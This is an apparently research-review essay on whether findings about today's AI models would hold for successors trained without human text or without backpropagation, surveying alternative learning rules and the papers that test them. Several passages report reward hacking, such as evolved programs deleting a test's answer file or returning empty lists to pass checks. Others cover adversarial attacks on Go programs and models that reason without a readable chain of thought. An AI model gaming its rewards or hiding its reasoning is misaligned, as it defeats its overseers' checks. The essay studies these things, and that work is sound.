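The finding that chatbots have a human-like character depends most on human text, because a system that never read about people would have no such character to imitate. Readable reasoning depends partly on human text. A transformer trained without it would still have to write out long calculations, but training would favour any code that helped it reach the answer. Researchers would have to decode this, much as they would with latent reasoning.

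Familiar concepts depend on human text less than one might expect, at least in chess and Go. People and programs play these games by the same exact rules, and both try to win. The concept of king safety is useful to both, whereas concepts such as politeness or ownership are useful mainly to someone who lives among people. AlphaZero's record gives us reason to expect that a successor would rediscover the structure of its environment, but much less reason to expect that one trained on, say, simulated physics would have concepts for human values.

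Reward hacking doesn't depend on human text. Go programs avoid it because they are rewarded for winning, which is exactly what their designers want and is completely defined by the rules. Few useful tasks have a reward that good. Adversarial weaknesses also occur in systems trained without human text. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), researchers trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play, when KataGo was running at superhuman settings.

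### Successors that start from human text

One could object that nobody will build a powerful general system from random weights and experience alone, even if Silver and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton are right to predict an "era of experience", in which agents learn mainly from their own interactions. Developers already have language models, and discarding them would throw away a great deal of readily available competence. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because a game of Go is short, easy to repeat and possible to simulate exactly. An agent that has to learn medicine or office work has no such simulator.

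The objection is probably right about the first such systems, so "undercut" is too strong a word for them, but it doesn't show that the findings would survive intact. Text would give a system its initial character, vocabulary and habit of reasoning in words. Learning from experience would then change these, and nobody has measured by how much. In *Absolute Zero*, for instance, the computer checks whether code runs and whether answers are correct. Those checks don't reward the model for reasoning readably or treating people well, so these traits would last only as long as they helped the score or didn't harm it. Familiar concepts are more likely to survive, since further learning is unlikely to remove a concept that still works. The system could also form new concepts that people have no names for, as AlphaZero did.

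| Finding | No human text | Human text, then mostly experience |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, human-like character | Undercut | To be re-measured |
| Reasoning in readable language | Undercut | To be re-measured |
| Features for concepts people already name | To be re-measured | Intact for familiar concepts, to be re-measured for new ones |
| Reward hacking | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured |
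| Adversarial weaknesses | Intact | Intact |

Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining text persist in weaker form after later training. This is the best evidence for the right-hand column, but the models were small and the later training was limited. Researchers could test the finding directly by giving two of these models the same long course of self-generated tasks. One model was pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AI and the other without them, and their misalignment scores start 36 percentage points apart. If the gap levelled off well above zero as training continued, developers could expect some of the character a successor gets from text to survive its later training. If the gap kept shrinking, they would need to know how fast before relying on that character.

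## Training without backpropagation

The chatbots, image models and Go programs of the last three sections differ in architecture, objective and data, but their developers trained all of them with backpropagation. Researchers have long looked for alternatives, partly because the brain probably learns in some other way. Backpropagation also forces a computer to store each layer's activity until the error reaches that layer, and the computer can't update a layer until it has passed the error back through all the layers above.

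Any learning algorithm has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, a problem called credit assignment. Some alternatives to backpropagation approximate the gradient it computes, and others don't. Findings about today's models are more likely to hold for networks trained with a rule that closely follows that gradient, because those networks are less likely to differ from today's.

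### One tiny network

Take a network with one input, $x = 1$, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit's activity is $w_1 x$ and the prediction is $w_2 w_1 x$. With $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, the prediction is 1. If the target is 2, the error $e$ is −1 and the loss, $\frac{1}{2}e^2$, is 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output. The weight $w_2$ multiplies an activity of 0.5, so its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. To reach $w_1$, the error passes back through $w_2$, which doubles it:

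$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = e \, w_2 \, x = -1 \times 2 \times 1 = -2$$

With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ rises to 0.7. If nothing else changes, the prediction becomes 1.4 and the loss falls to 0.18.

In a larger network, $w_2$ becomes a table of weights between two layers, and the backward pass uses the same table with rows and columns swapped. A computer can do this easily, but in a brain, the connections that carry signals back would need the same strengths as those that carry signals forward, and nobody knows how they could match. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

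### Random feedback

Feedback alignment avoids the problem by replacing $w_2$ in the backward pass with a fixed random number, $b$. If $b$ is 0.7, the estimated gradient for $w_1$ is −0.7. With the same step size, $w_1$ moves to 0.57, a smaller step in the right direction, and the loss falls to 0.37. If $b$ is −0.7, the estimate is +0.7, so $w_1$ falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.65.

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, a comparison of nine brain-inspired rules, give the general condition for the feedback to help. On average, training needs

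$$e^\top W B e > 0$$

where $W$ is the table of forward weights and $B$ the random table that replaces it in the backward pass. In the tiny network this product is 1.4 in the first case and −1.4 in the second.

A random feedback weight is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, but training can still work because the forward weights change to suit the feedback. With $b = -0.7$, the wrong steps lower $w_1$ until the hidden unit's activity is negative. The output weight still gets its true gradient, $e w_1 x$, which is now positive, so $w_2$ falls and eventually becomes negative. It then has the same sign as $b$, so the feedback to $w_1$ has the correct sign. If the steps are small, the loss climbs to about 6 before falling to zero, with $w_1$ near −2.09 and $w_2$ near −0.96.

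Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, describe the same process in large networks, where better alignment usually goes with better performance. But good alignment doesn't guarantee good performance. In an experiment in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (2023), the forward weights were initially identical to the feedback weights. Alignment was high from the start, but the network still trained badly.

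Other methods learn the feedback weights instead of leaving them fixed. The Kolen–Pollack rule makes the same change to $w_2$ and $b$ at every step and also shrinks both slightly. The shared changes don't affect the difference between them, and the shrinking gradually removes it. If $w_2$ starts at 2, $b$ starts at −0.7 and both shrink by 1% a step, the gap falls from 2.7 to about 0.13 in 300 steps. A weight mirror sends noise through the network and sets each feedback weight from the correlation between the two units it joins. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) introduced product feedback alignment, which returns the error through an extra group of neurons. The forward weight comes to match the product of two feedback weights, such as 0.5 and 4, and doesn't need to equal either one.

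As the feedback weights become proportional to the forward weights, all of these methods turn into backpropagation.

### Trial and error on the weights

Evolution strategies, which OpenAI used on Atari games in 2017, involve no backward pass at all. For the tiny network, the training program could try $w_1 = 0.6$ and $w_1 = 0.4$. The predictions are 1.2 and 0.8 and the losses are 0.32 and 0.72, so the slope is

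$$\frac{0.32 - 0.72}{0.6 - 0.4} = -2$$

This is exactly the gradient that backpropagation found. With many weights, testing each one separately would take far too long, so the program changes all of them at once, by random amounts, in each of $N$ copies:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, L(w + \sigma v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ holds one random number per weight and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a broad class of networks, the average of this estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of weights, $d$, grows, provided $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

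The theorem describes an average over infinitely many copies, but a real run uses a finite number. When the number of copies $N$ is much smaller than the number of weights $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{N/d}$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Thirty copies of a model with 7 billion weights give a cosine of about 0.00007. An evolution strategy can therefore follow the gradient on average even though almost every individual step is nearly perpendicular to it.

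### Networks that settle

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. It lets the network's activity change before its weights do. In the tiny network it has four steps:

1. Run the network forward. The hidden activity, $h$, is 0.5 and the prediction is 1.
2. Fix the output at the target, 2.
3. Keep the weights still and adjust $h$ to lower the total mismatch, $F = \frac{1}{2}(h - w_1 x)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(2 - w_2 h)^2$. It settles at 0.9, which leaves a mismatch of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output.
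4. Change each weight to reduce the mismatch beside it.

Step 4 gives a gradient of −0.4 for $w_1$, a fifth of the true one, and −0.18 for $w_2$, where backpropagation gave −0.5. Because the two gradients shrink by different factors, the weights move in a different direction as well as by a smaller amount. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) shows that a settled network without shortcut connections follows the gradient of a rescaled version of the ordinary loss. In this example, the loss is divided by $1 + w_2^2 = 5$. Because this factor depends on a weight, it changes the shape of the loss, and Innocenti finds that under certain conditions the new shape is much easier to descend.

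Predictive coding matches backpropagation, up to a scale factor at each layer, if the settling stops almost at once. After one step of size 0.1, $h$ has moved from 0.5 to 0.7. The hidden mismatch is then 0.2, exactly a tenth of the signal backpropagation would send. The signal shrinks by another factor of ten at each further layer back. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* (Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error needs one settling step per layer to travel back and shrinks exponentially on the way, so the early layers of a deep network hardly learn.

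Equilibrium propagation also uses a network that settles, but it only nudges the output towards the target. The network first settles freely. Then a pull of strength $\beta$ draws the output towards the target and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two states at its own ends, divided by $\beta$. If the tiny network uses the same mismatch as before, with the output now free to move, the estimate for $w_1$ is

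$$-\frac{2}{1 + 5\beta}$$

This is −1.33 when $\beta$ is 0.1, −1.90 when it is 0.01, and approaches −2 as the pull weakens. A weak pull produces a tiny difference between the two states, so any noise in the device makes it hard to measure.

### Forward-forward

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer its own objective. In one version for images, the training program writes a label onto each picture, using the correct label to make a positive example and a wrong one to make a negative example. Each layer computes its "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its weights to raise goodness for positive examples and lower it for negative ones. It rescales its activity before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could distinguish positive from negative examples by the size of the signal and would learn nothing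 new. To classify a new picture, the program can try every label and choose the one with the highest goodness.

No gradient passes from one layer to another. If the tiny network's input were a positive example, the hidden unit would raise $w_1$ whatever the value of $w_2$, and with $w_2 = -2$ that would move the prediction further from the target. A layer can still use the ordinary gradient of its own goodness, but no setting turns the whole method into backpropagation.

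| Rule | Gradient it uses for $w_1$ | When it matches backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −2 | Always |
| Feedback alignment | −0.7 or +0.7 | Feedback weights proportional to forward weights |
| Evolution strategies | −2 | Tiny changes and a very large population |
| Predictive coding, fully settled | −0.4 | Only at the very start of settling, apart from a factor for each layer |
| Equilibrium propagation, $\beta = 0.1$ | −1.33 | A vanishingly weak pull |
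| Forward-forward | Depends only on the layer's own goodness | Never |

### Results on images

Backpropagation's advantage first became obvious on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) trained the same 50-layer network on it with several rules. Plain feedback alignment got 98.9% of the test pictures wrong, barely better than guessing. Feedback with the right signs but the wrong sizes got 33.8% wrong. The two methods that learn the feedback, the weight mirror and Kolen–Pollack, got 23.4% and 23.9% wrong, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation.

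So a rule can perform almost as well as backpropagation without copying the forward weights, as long as it ends up with nearly the same gradient. How well it performs still depends on the network. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) found that Kolen–Pollack matched backpropagation on two standard networks but fell behind on a revised 50-layer design and on versions with 101 and 152 layers.

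Direct feedback alignment departs further from backpropagation by sending the output error straight to every layer through a fixed random table, so all the layers can update at the same time. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed table can work well in a deep network, because a hidden unit's effect on the output varies from one input to the next. They instead give each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the output, and use it to produce the feedback. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, this raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 60.6% to 81.5% when all the layers learned in parallel, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. With 100 categories, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation. A shallower network matched backpropagation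 on the 100 categories, which fits the view that depth is the main difficulty.

Predictive coding has also been hard to scale to deep networks. Innocenti's version, μPC, changes how the network scales its weights and activities, and it trained networks of more than 100 layers with little tuning. It was competitive with backpropagation, but only on simple classification tasks. Innocenti also proves that μPC converges to backpropagation in a limit, so part of its success may come from its similarity to backpropagation. Casnici and colleagues instead gave the layers learned feedback directly from the output, so that no layer has to wait for the error. This cut training time by more than 60% compared with standard predictive coding, in networks of up to nine layers.

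Forward-forward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 59% in Hinton's original work to more than 90%. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built one of the strongest versions and compared it with a network that had the same layers and training recipe but let gradients cross between layers, which is close to an ideal swap experiment. On an artificial task with labels assigned by a small random network, forward-forward went from 0.23 percentage points behind with 5 classes to 2 points ahead with 50. On real images the trend reversed, and its deficit grew from 2.4 points with 10 classes to 5.9 with 100.

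Chen's explanation is that more classes in the artificial task mostly meant more outputs, while more classes of real pictures also meant finer distinctions. Someone who had seen only the artificial results would have predicted that forward-forward gains on backpropagation as tasks grow. On larger photographs in 100 categories, Chen's version scored 49.4%, against 75.6% for a well-known network trained with backpropagation, although the two networks had different architectures. On an 8-gigabyte graphics card, forward-forward used 7.9 gigabytes and ordinary backpropagation with small batches used 4.2, although forward-forward is usually said to save memory.

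### Language models from scratch

For a while, direct feedback alignment seemed a serious candidate for training language models. *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020) used it to train a transformer on more than 100 million tokens, among other tasks. One successful run isn't enough to judge whether the method is worth using, because a somewhat worse model could still be preferable if it took much less compute to train.

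Filipovich and colleagues trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million weights on 30 billion tokens, using either backpropagation or direct feedback alignment, and fitted a scaling curve to each method. Direct feedback alignment skips the backward pass, which saves about a third of the computation. But its scaling exponent was 0.040, compared with 0.071 for backpropagation, so ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 9% rather than 15%. Within the range they tested, backpropagation gave the better model at every compute budget, and the gap widened with scale.

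Filipovich and colleagues undercounted the compute that direct feedback alignment used, because they left out the ordinary backpropagation they ran inside each block of layers. Backpropagation still did better, even when they assumed that direct feedback alignment needed no compute after the forward pass. They acknowledge that new techniques might close the gap. Lin and colleagues' helper networks are one candidate, but they have so far been tested only on tasks other than language.

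Evolution strategies have a different problem, which is that making and running so many altered copies takes a lot of computation. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, reduces it. Changing every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 table would normally take nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies each number in one by each number in the other to get the changes. Each copy's changes are therefore very simple, but their sum over many copies can still move the weights in any direction. The method made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights.

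They used it to train a small language model that would be hard to train with backpropagation. All its weights are 8-bit whole numbers, and its only nonlinearity comes from cutting off values that are too large to store. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts each character of text. A transformer with the same number of layers, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58.

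Evolution strategies got the better score, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. The transformer was also trained with the plainest kind of gradient descent, which suits transformers poorly, and both scores are bad by current standards, since large language models get below 1 bit per byte. Still, the experiment shows that someone with plenty of computation and little data can pretrain a language model without gradients. The model trained with evolution strategies is also a recurrent network of the older, fully nonlinear kind, which could in principle reason at length without writing anything down. A new learning algorithm that made such networks practical to train could therefore lead to models that reason without a chain of thought people can read.

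Recurrent networks pose a second credit assignment problem, because an early step may cause an error much later. Backpropagation handles this by storing the whole sequence and working back through it. A rule called e-prop instead keeps a fading record of recent activity at each connection and combines it with an error signal as the network runs. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, reports that e-prop has come close to backpropagation on recognising speech sounds and on two Atari games but hasn't matched a mainstream transformer on language.

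### Fine-tuning, and the frontier

Evolution strategies do much better when they start from a pretrained model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight of models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies at each step. The task was a number puzzle, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 55.1%. A Llama model with 8 billion weights improved from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning method. They used one group of settings for all the evolution runs and searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run, so the choice of settings didn't favor evolution strategies, but the comparison covered only one kind of puzzle.

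Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a recurrent model with 14 billion weights, which raised its score on one year's AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. On a harder competition, its score rose only from 11% to 13%. With Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method.

Surprisingly, 30 random changes can improve a model with billions of weights, even though the estimate they give bears little resemblance to the gradient. A likely reason is that after pretraining, many different small changes improve performance on a narrow task, so the search doesn't need to find one particular direction. Reinforcement learning also gives backpropagation less information to use, since a whole answer may earn a single score. In pretraining, every token supplies its own error, and backpropagation uses all of these errors in one pass.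 Sarkar and colleagues found that a population of 2 did far worse than large ones when training from scratch.

No published work has come close to training a frontier model from scratch without backpropagation. The largest transformers in the direct feedback alignment study had less than a thousandth as many weights as the largest language models, and they already performed worse than transformers trained with backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no strictly local rule, one that uses only information available at each connection, has matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet or on large language models with comparable computation. The weight mirror doesn't contradict this conclusion, because it still passes an error back through every layer and so isn't strictly local.

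Part of the gap between backpropagation and other learning rules may come from hardware, since GPUs suit backpropagation's large matrix multiplications and other chips might favour local rules. The brain also gives us reason to think that some other algorithm can work at scale. But among the rules tested so far, those that did best at training networks from scratch on hard tasks were mostly those that came closest to the backpropagation gradient. If that pattern holds, a successor with a new learning algorithm may resemble deep learning more than expected, although similar gradients don't guarantee similar trained networks.

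A partial change is more likely to come first. A developer could pretrain a model with backpropagation and then use an evolution strategy for the later stages, where evolution strategies are already competitive. Sarkar and colleagues suggest using one to train a model together with parts that have no gradient, such as a symbolic calculator or the harness the model will run in. Such a system would get most of its knowledge from the same process as today's chatbots, so findings about pretraining would still apply, but researchers would need to retest findings about reinforcement learning.

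## Whether the learning algorithm changes what is learned

Backpropagation and an evolution strategy can train the same architecture on the same data. Some researchers think the data and architecture largely determine the result, so any method that fits the data will find much the same network. If so, most findings about today's models would survive a new learning algorithm. Others think the path a method takes through the possible weights has a lasting effect on the network. Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently, so the first group could be right about the answers and the second about the computation.

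### Guessing the weights

A large network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so an enormous number of weight settings fit the data perfectly. Some of these do well on new examples and others do badly. Gradient descent usually finds a good one, and the common explanation is that gradient descent favours such settings. The volume hypothesis holds instead that good settings take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any search would end up at one.

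The cleanest test is guess and check, in which a program draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. Each guess is independent of the last, so the search follows no path. If the networks it finds do as well on new examples as those from gradient descent, that supports the hypothesis. But the search can take too many guesses to be practical. If a random network had a one-in-ten chance of naming each picture correctly, fitting 30 pictures would take around $10^{30}$ guesses. Peleg and Hein (2024) therefore used two categories and at most 32 training examples, and found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes indirectly, with much more data, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

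Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The hidden table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. In the basic version, the learner's guess is a product of $d$ tables of weights:

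$$W = W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$$

Here $d$ is the depth, and the size $k$ of the inner tables is the width. When $k$ is large, each entry of $W$ adds up so many random terms that the entries behave like independent random numbers. A guess that matches the known sums is then no more likely to get the rest of the table right:

$$P(\text{good on new sums} \mid \text{fits known sums}) - P(\text{good on new sums}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

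In a wide network, guess and check does no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Earlier work proved that gradient descent started from small random weights recovers the table in a two-layer case. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good results.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random tables is nearly always close to the simple kind, so a guess that fits is usually right, and the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. Both theorems have narrow conditions. The one about width covers only activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs as mirror images, which excludes the popular ReLU. The one about depth covers only networks with no activation function. The theorems refute the claim that any method that fits the data will do, but they don't show which case a transformer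 resembles.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested small image networks, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights that could each be only +1 or −1. Instead of waiting for a lucky guess, their program wanders through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate, $g(A, Q)$, of how many settings have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It accepts a move to a setting with accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ with probability

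$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

and raises the estimate for wherever it ends up. A move to a rarer combination always goes through, while a move to one that is 100 times as common goes through 1% of the time. Eventually the program visits every combination about equally often, and the estimates then show how common each one is. Among the settings that fit all the training data, the most common test accuracy is the one that guess and check would almost certainly reach.

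For one of the three networks, on handwritten digits, the results were as follows:

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, which could explain why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. But random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. With more data, this ratio rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on pictures of clothing. So it isn't clear that the advantage of gradient descent is disappearing, and extrapolating from 600 examples to the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model would be very speculative either way.

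To study why the amount of data matters, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 digits. All three networks fitted the 1% sample. They estimated the size of the low-error region around each network's weights by moving the weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the error on that sample became too large. The network trained on the full set did far better on new digits, but its region was much smaller than that of the network trained only on the 1% sample. Adding data shrank almost every region, and the regions around poor solutions shrank faster.

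This fits the volume hypothesis fairly well for pictures, though Fan and colleagues found exceptions on two other tasks. It also means that better solutions exist even when data is scarce, and that today's training misses them. A successor that learned from few examples would have to find such solutions, so the assumption that every method reaches the same solution probably wouldn't hold for it.

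All of these studies measure accuracy on new examples, so they can't show whether the networks are alike inside.

### The Picbreeder skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures much as others breed dogs. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites, and the site produced altered offspring. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the network's weights and occasionally added units and connections. Nobody set a target, and users followed whatever looked interesting.

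These networks are useful for studying internals because researchers can see everything they do. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also draw the activity of each hidden unit as a picture.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that users had bred to produce a picture of a skull, and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel, and the skull it produces looks identical to the first.

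The two networks' hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The gradient-trained network has irregular patterns instead, and the two halves of the face match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, whereas changing any weight in the gradient-trained network just distorts the picture.

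Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's internals a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps unrelated regularities separate. They call the other kind a fractured entangled representation, in which several unconnected pieces do the same job and interfere with unrelated ones. They found the same contrast in two more Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. The contrast also held when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, so it doesn't seem to depend on looking at individual units.

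The skull's ancestry suggests how this happened. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent trained the network directly to match the finished picture, which didn't require learning symmetry separately.

The experiment changed much more than the learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that evolution produces clean internals and gradient descent produces messy ones. People chose which pictures survived, and people like symmetry. The evolved network started small and grew, while the gradient-trained one was full size from the start. The target picture came from the evolved network, which guaranteed that a neat solution of that kind existed. Each network learned a single picture, so the gradient-trained one never saw a second skull that might have made a general concept of skulls useful.

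Kumar and colleagues decline to blame gradient descent in general. They expect fractured representations from evolutionary algorithms too, especially with one fixed objective. Their best evidence is a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no people involved. The resulting networks needed many more units and connections than the originals. Larger size is only weak evidence of fracture, but this is much closer to a fair comparison, and it suggests that having a fixed target matters more than having gradients. If so, the skull is better evidence about training objectives than about learning algorithms.

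Two follow-ups point the same way. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error a small helper network makes when it compresses the main network's internal activity and then tries to rebuild it. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so reducing this error pushes the main network to form them. When trained by gradient descent with this term, the network reproduced the Picbreeder butterfly using visibly more regular hidden units.

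They also tried the method on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. Transformers often memorise the training problems quickly and work out the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. With the best version of the method, the transformer worked out the rule in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. That figure leaves out the extra work of training the helper.

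Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference has practical consequences. They trained networks on one part of a picture, such as the region around the skull's mouth, first towards an open mouth and then back to a closed one. After 30 rounds, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. On all four tasks of this kind, the evolved networks did less damage than the gradient-trained ones. But when the task was to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, every network forgot badly.

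Gradient-trained networks with the same architecture as the evolved networks forgot even more than larger ones, so a compact architecture doesn't explain the result. Gradient-trained networks did forget less when their internal representations were better. Rewarding a network for left–right symmetry while it learned the butterfly reduced later forgetting by 47%, and rewarding the wrong symmetry made forgetting worse.

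It is uncertain whether any of this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned one general way to add, or enough separate ways that the gaps no longer show. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the skull paper and the helper network paper, so the case would be stronger if another group found the same thing in a language model.

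Bugs can also distort comparisons between learning rules. A 2026 paper ranked several rules by how closely the trained networks matched brain activity, and the ranking reversed after a bug was fixed. Networks often still learn from slightly wrong feedback, so a mistake in the code can look like a property of the rule. Researchers can catch many such mistakes by nudging a few weights and checking that the loss changes as the rule predicts. They should also include an untrained network as a control.

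### Evolution and reward hacking

Language models offer a more direct comparison. Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning on number puzzles, and also used both to train a model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on length, so a model could score well by writing brief nonsense. Models trained with reinforcement learning did this unless the researchers penalised them for moving too far from their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't, even without the penalty.

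One plausible reason is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a cloud of altered copies:

$$J_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_v\,[R(w + \sigma v)]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $v$ is a random change to the weights and $\sigma$ sets its size. Suppose an honest solution earns 1 and almost every altered copy still earns 1. A cheat earns 3, but only 20% of altered copies can still do it and the rest earn nothing. The cheat's average is 0.6, so the evolution strategy prefers honesty, while a method that scores only the unaltered network prefers the cheat. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, found that simulated walkers trained this way did withstand random changes to their weights better than walkers trained by other methods.

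This protects only against fragile cheats. An easy cheat that still works after small changes to the weights will do well in the average, and evolution has often found such cheats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of stories from researchers in the field. In one, simulated creatures meant to evolve fast walking grew tall and fell over, which scored well for speed. In another, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software had to fix a list-sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list. On another task, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and evolution found a version that deleted the file and output nothing.

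Networks trained with modern evolution strategies also find unintended ways to score points. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In Q*bert, one network found a bug that let it collect points almost without limit. Another repeatedly jumped off the edge to lure an enemy into following, because this earned enough points to win back the life it lost.

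So reward hacking can happen without gradients. The result on short answers is a good reason to expect its frequency to differ without them, but that result comes from one simple task, and the usual penalty also prevented cheating under reinforcement learning.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi et al., 2026) found that an evolution strategy nearly matched reinforcement learning on new tasks but did more damage to the model's earlier abilities. The evolution strategy's changes to the weights were much larger and affected many more of them. One would expect this, because each step of an evolution strategy is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so most of the step does nothing for the new task and can disturb other abilities. This matters for safety because a developer who uses an evolution strategy late in training could erode good behaviour that the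 model learned earlier.

### Adversarial examples

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, Mohamed Akrout (2019) tested networks trained with feedback alignment, a rule that sends errors back through fixed random weights. Akrout reported that they still classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly under adversarial attack, compared with 0.03% for networks trained with backpropagation. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures.

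Before accepting this, we need to know which gradient the attack used. An attacker wants to change the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Take the tiny network from the discussion of learning rules, with $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$, an input of 1, a target of 2 and a loss of 0.5. The true gradient for the input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = e\,w_2\,w_1 = -1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = -1$$

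so the attacker lowers the input. At 0.9, the loss rises to 0.605. Now suppose the attacker sends the error back through a random feedback weight of −0.7 in place of $w_2$. The estimate becomes +0.35, the attacker raises the input to 1.1, and the loss falls to 0.405. The attack has made the network's answer better.

The network in this example is no more robust than before. Anyone who has its weights can compute the true gradient with ordinary backpropagation, whichever rule trained it. An attack that uses the random feedback instead would test the feedback rather than the network, and there are signs that this happened. An accuracy of 98% is about what such networks achieve on digits with no attack. Akrout also found that adversarial examples made from these networks didn't fool other networks, which is unsurprising if the gradients used to make them were inaccurate.

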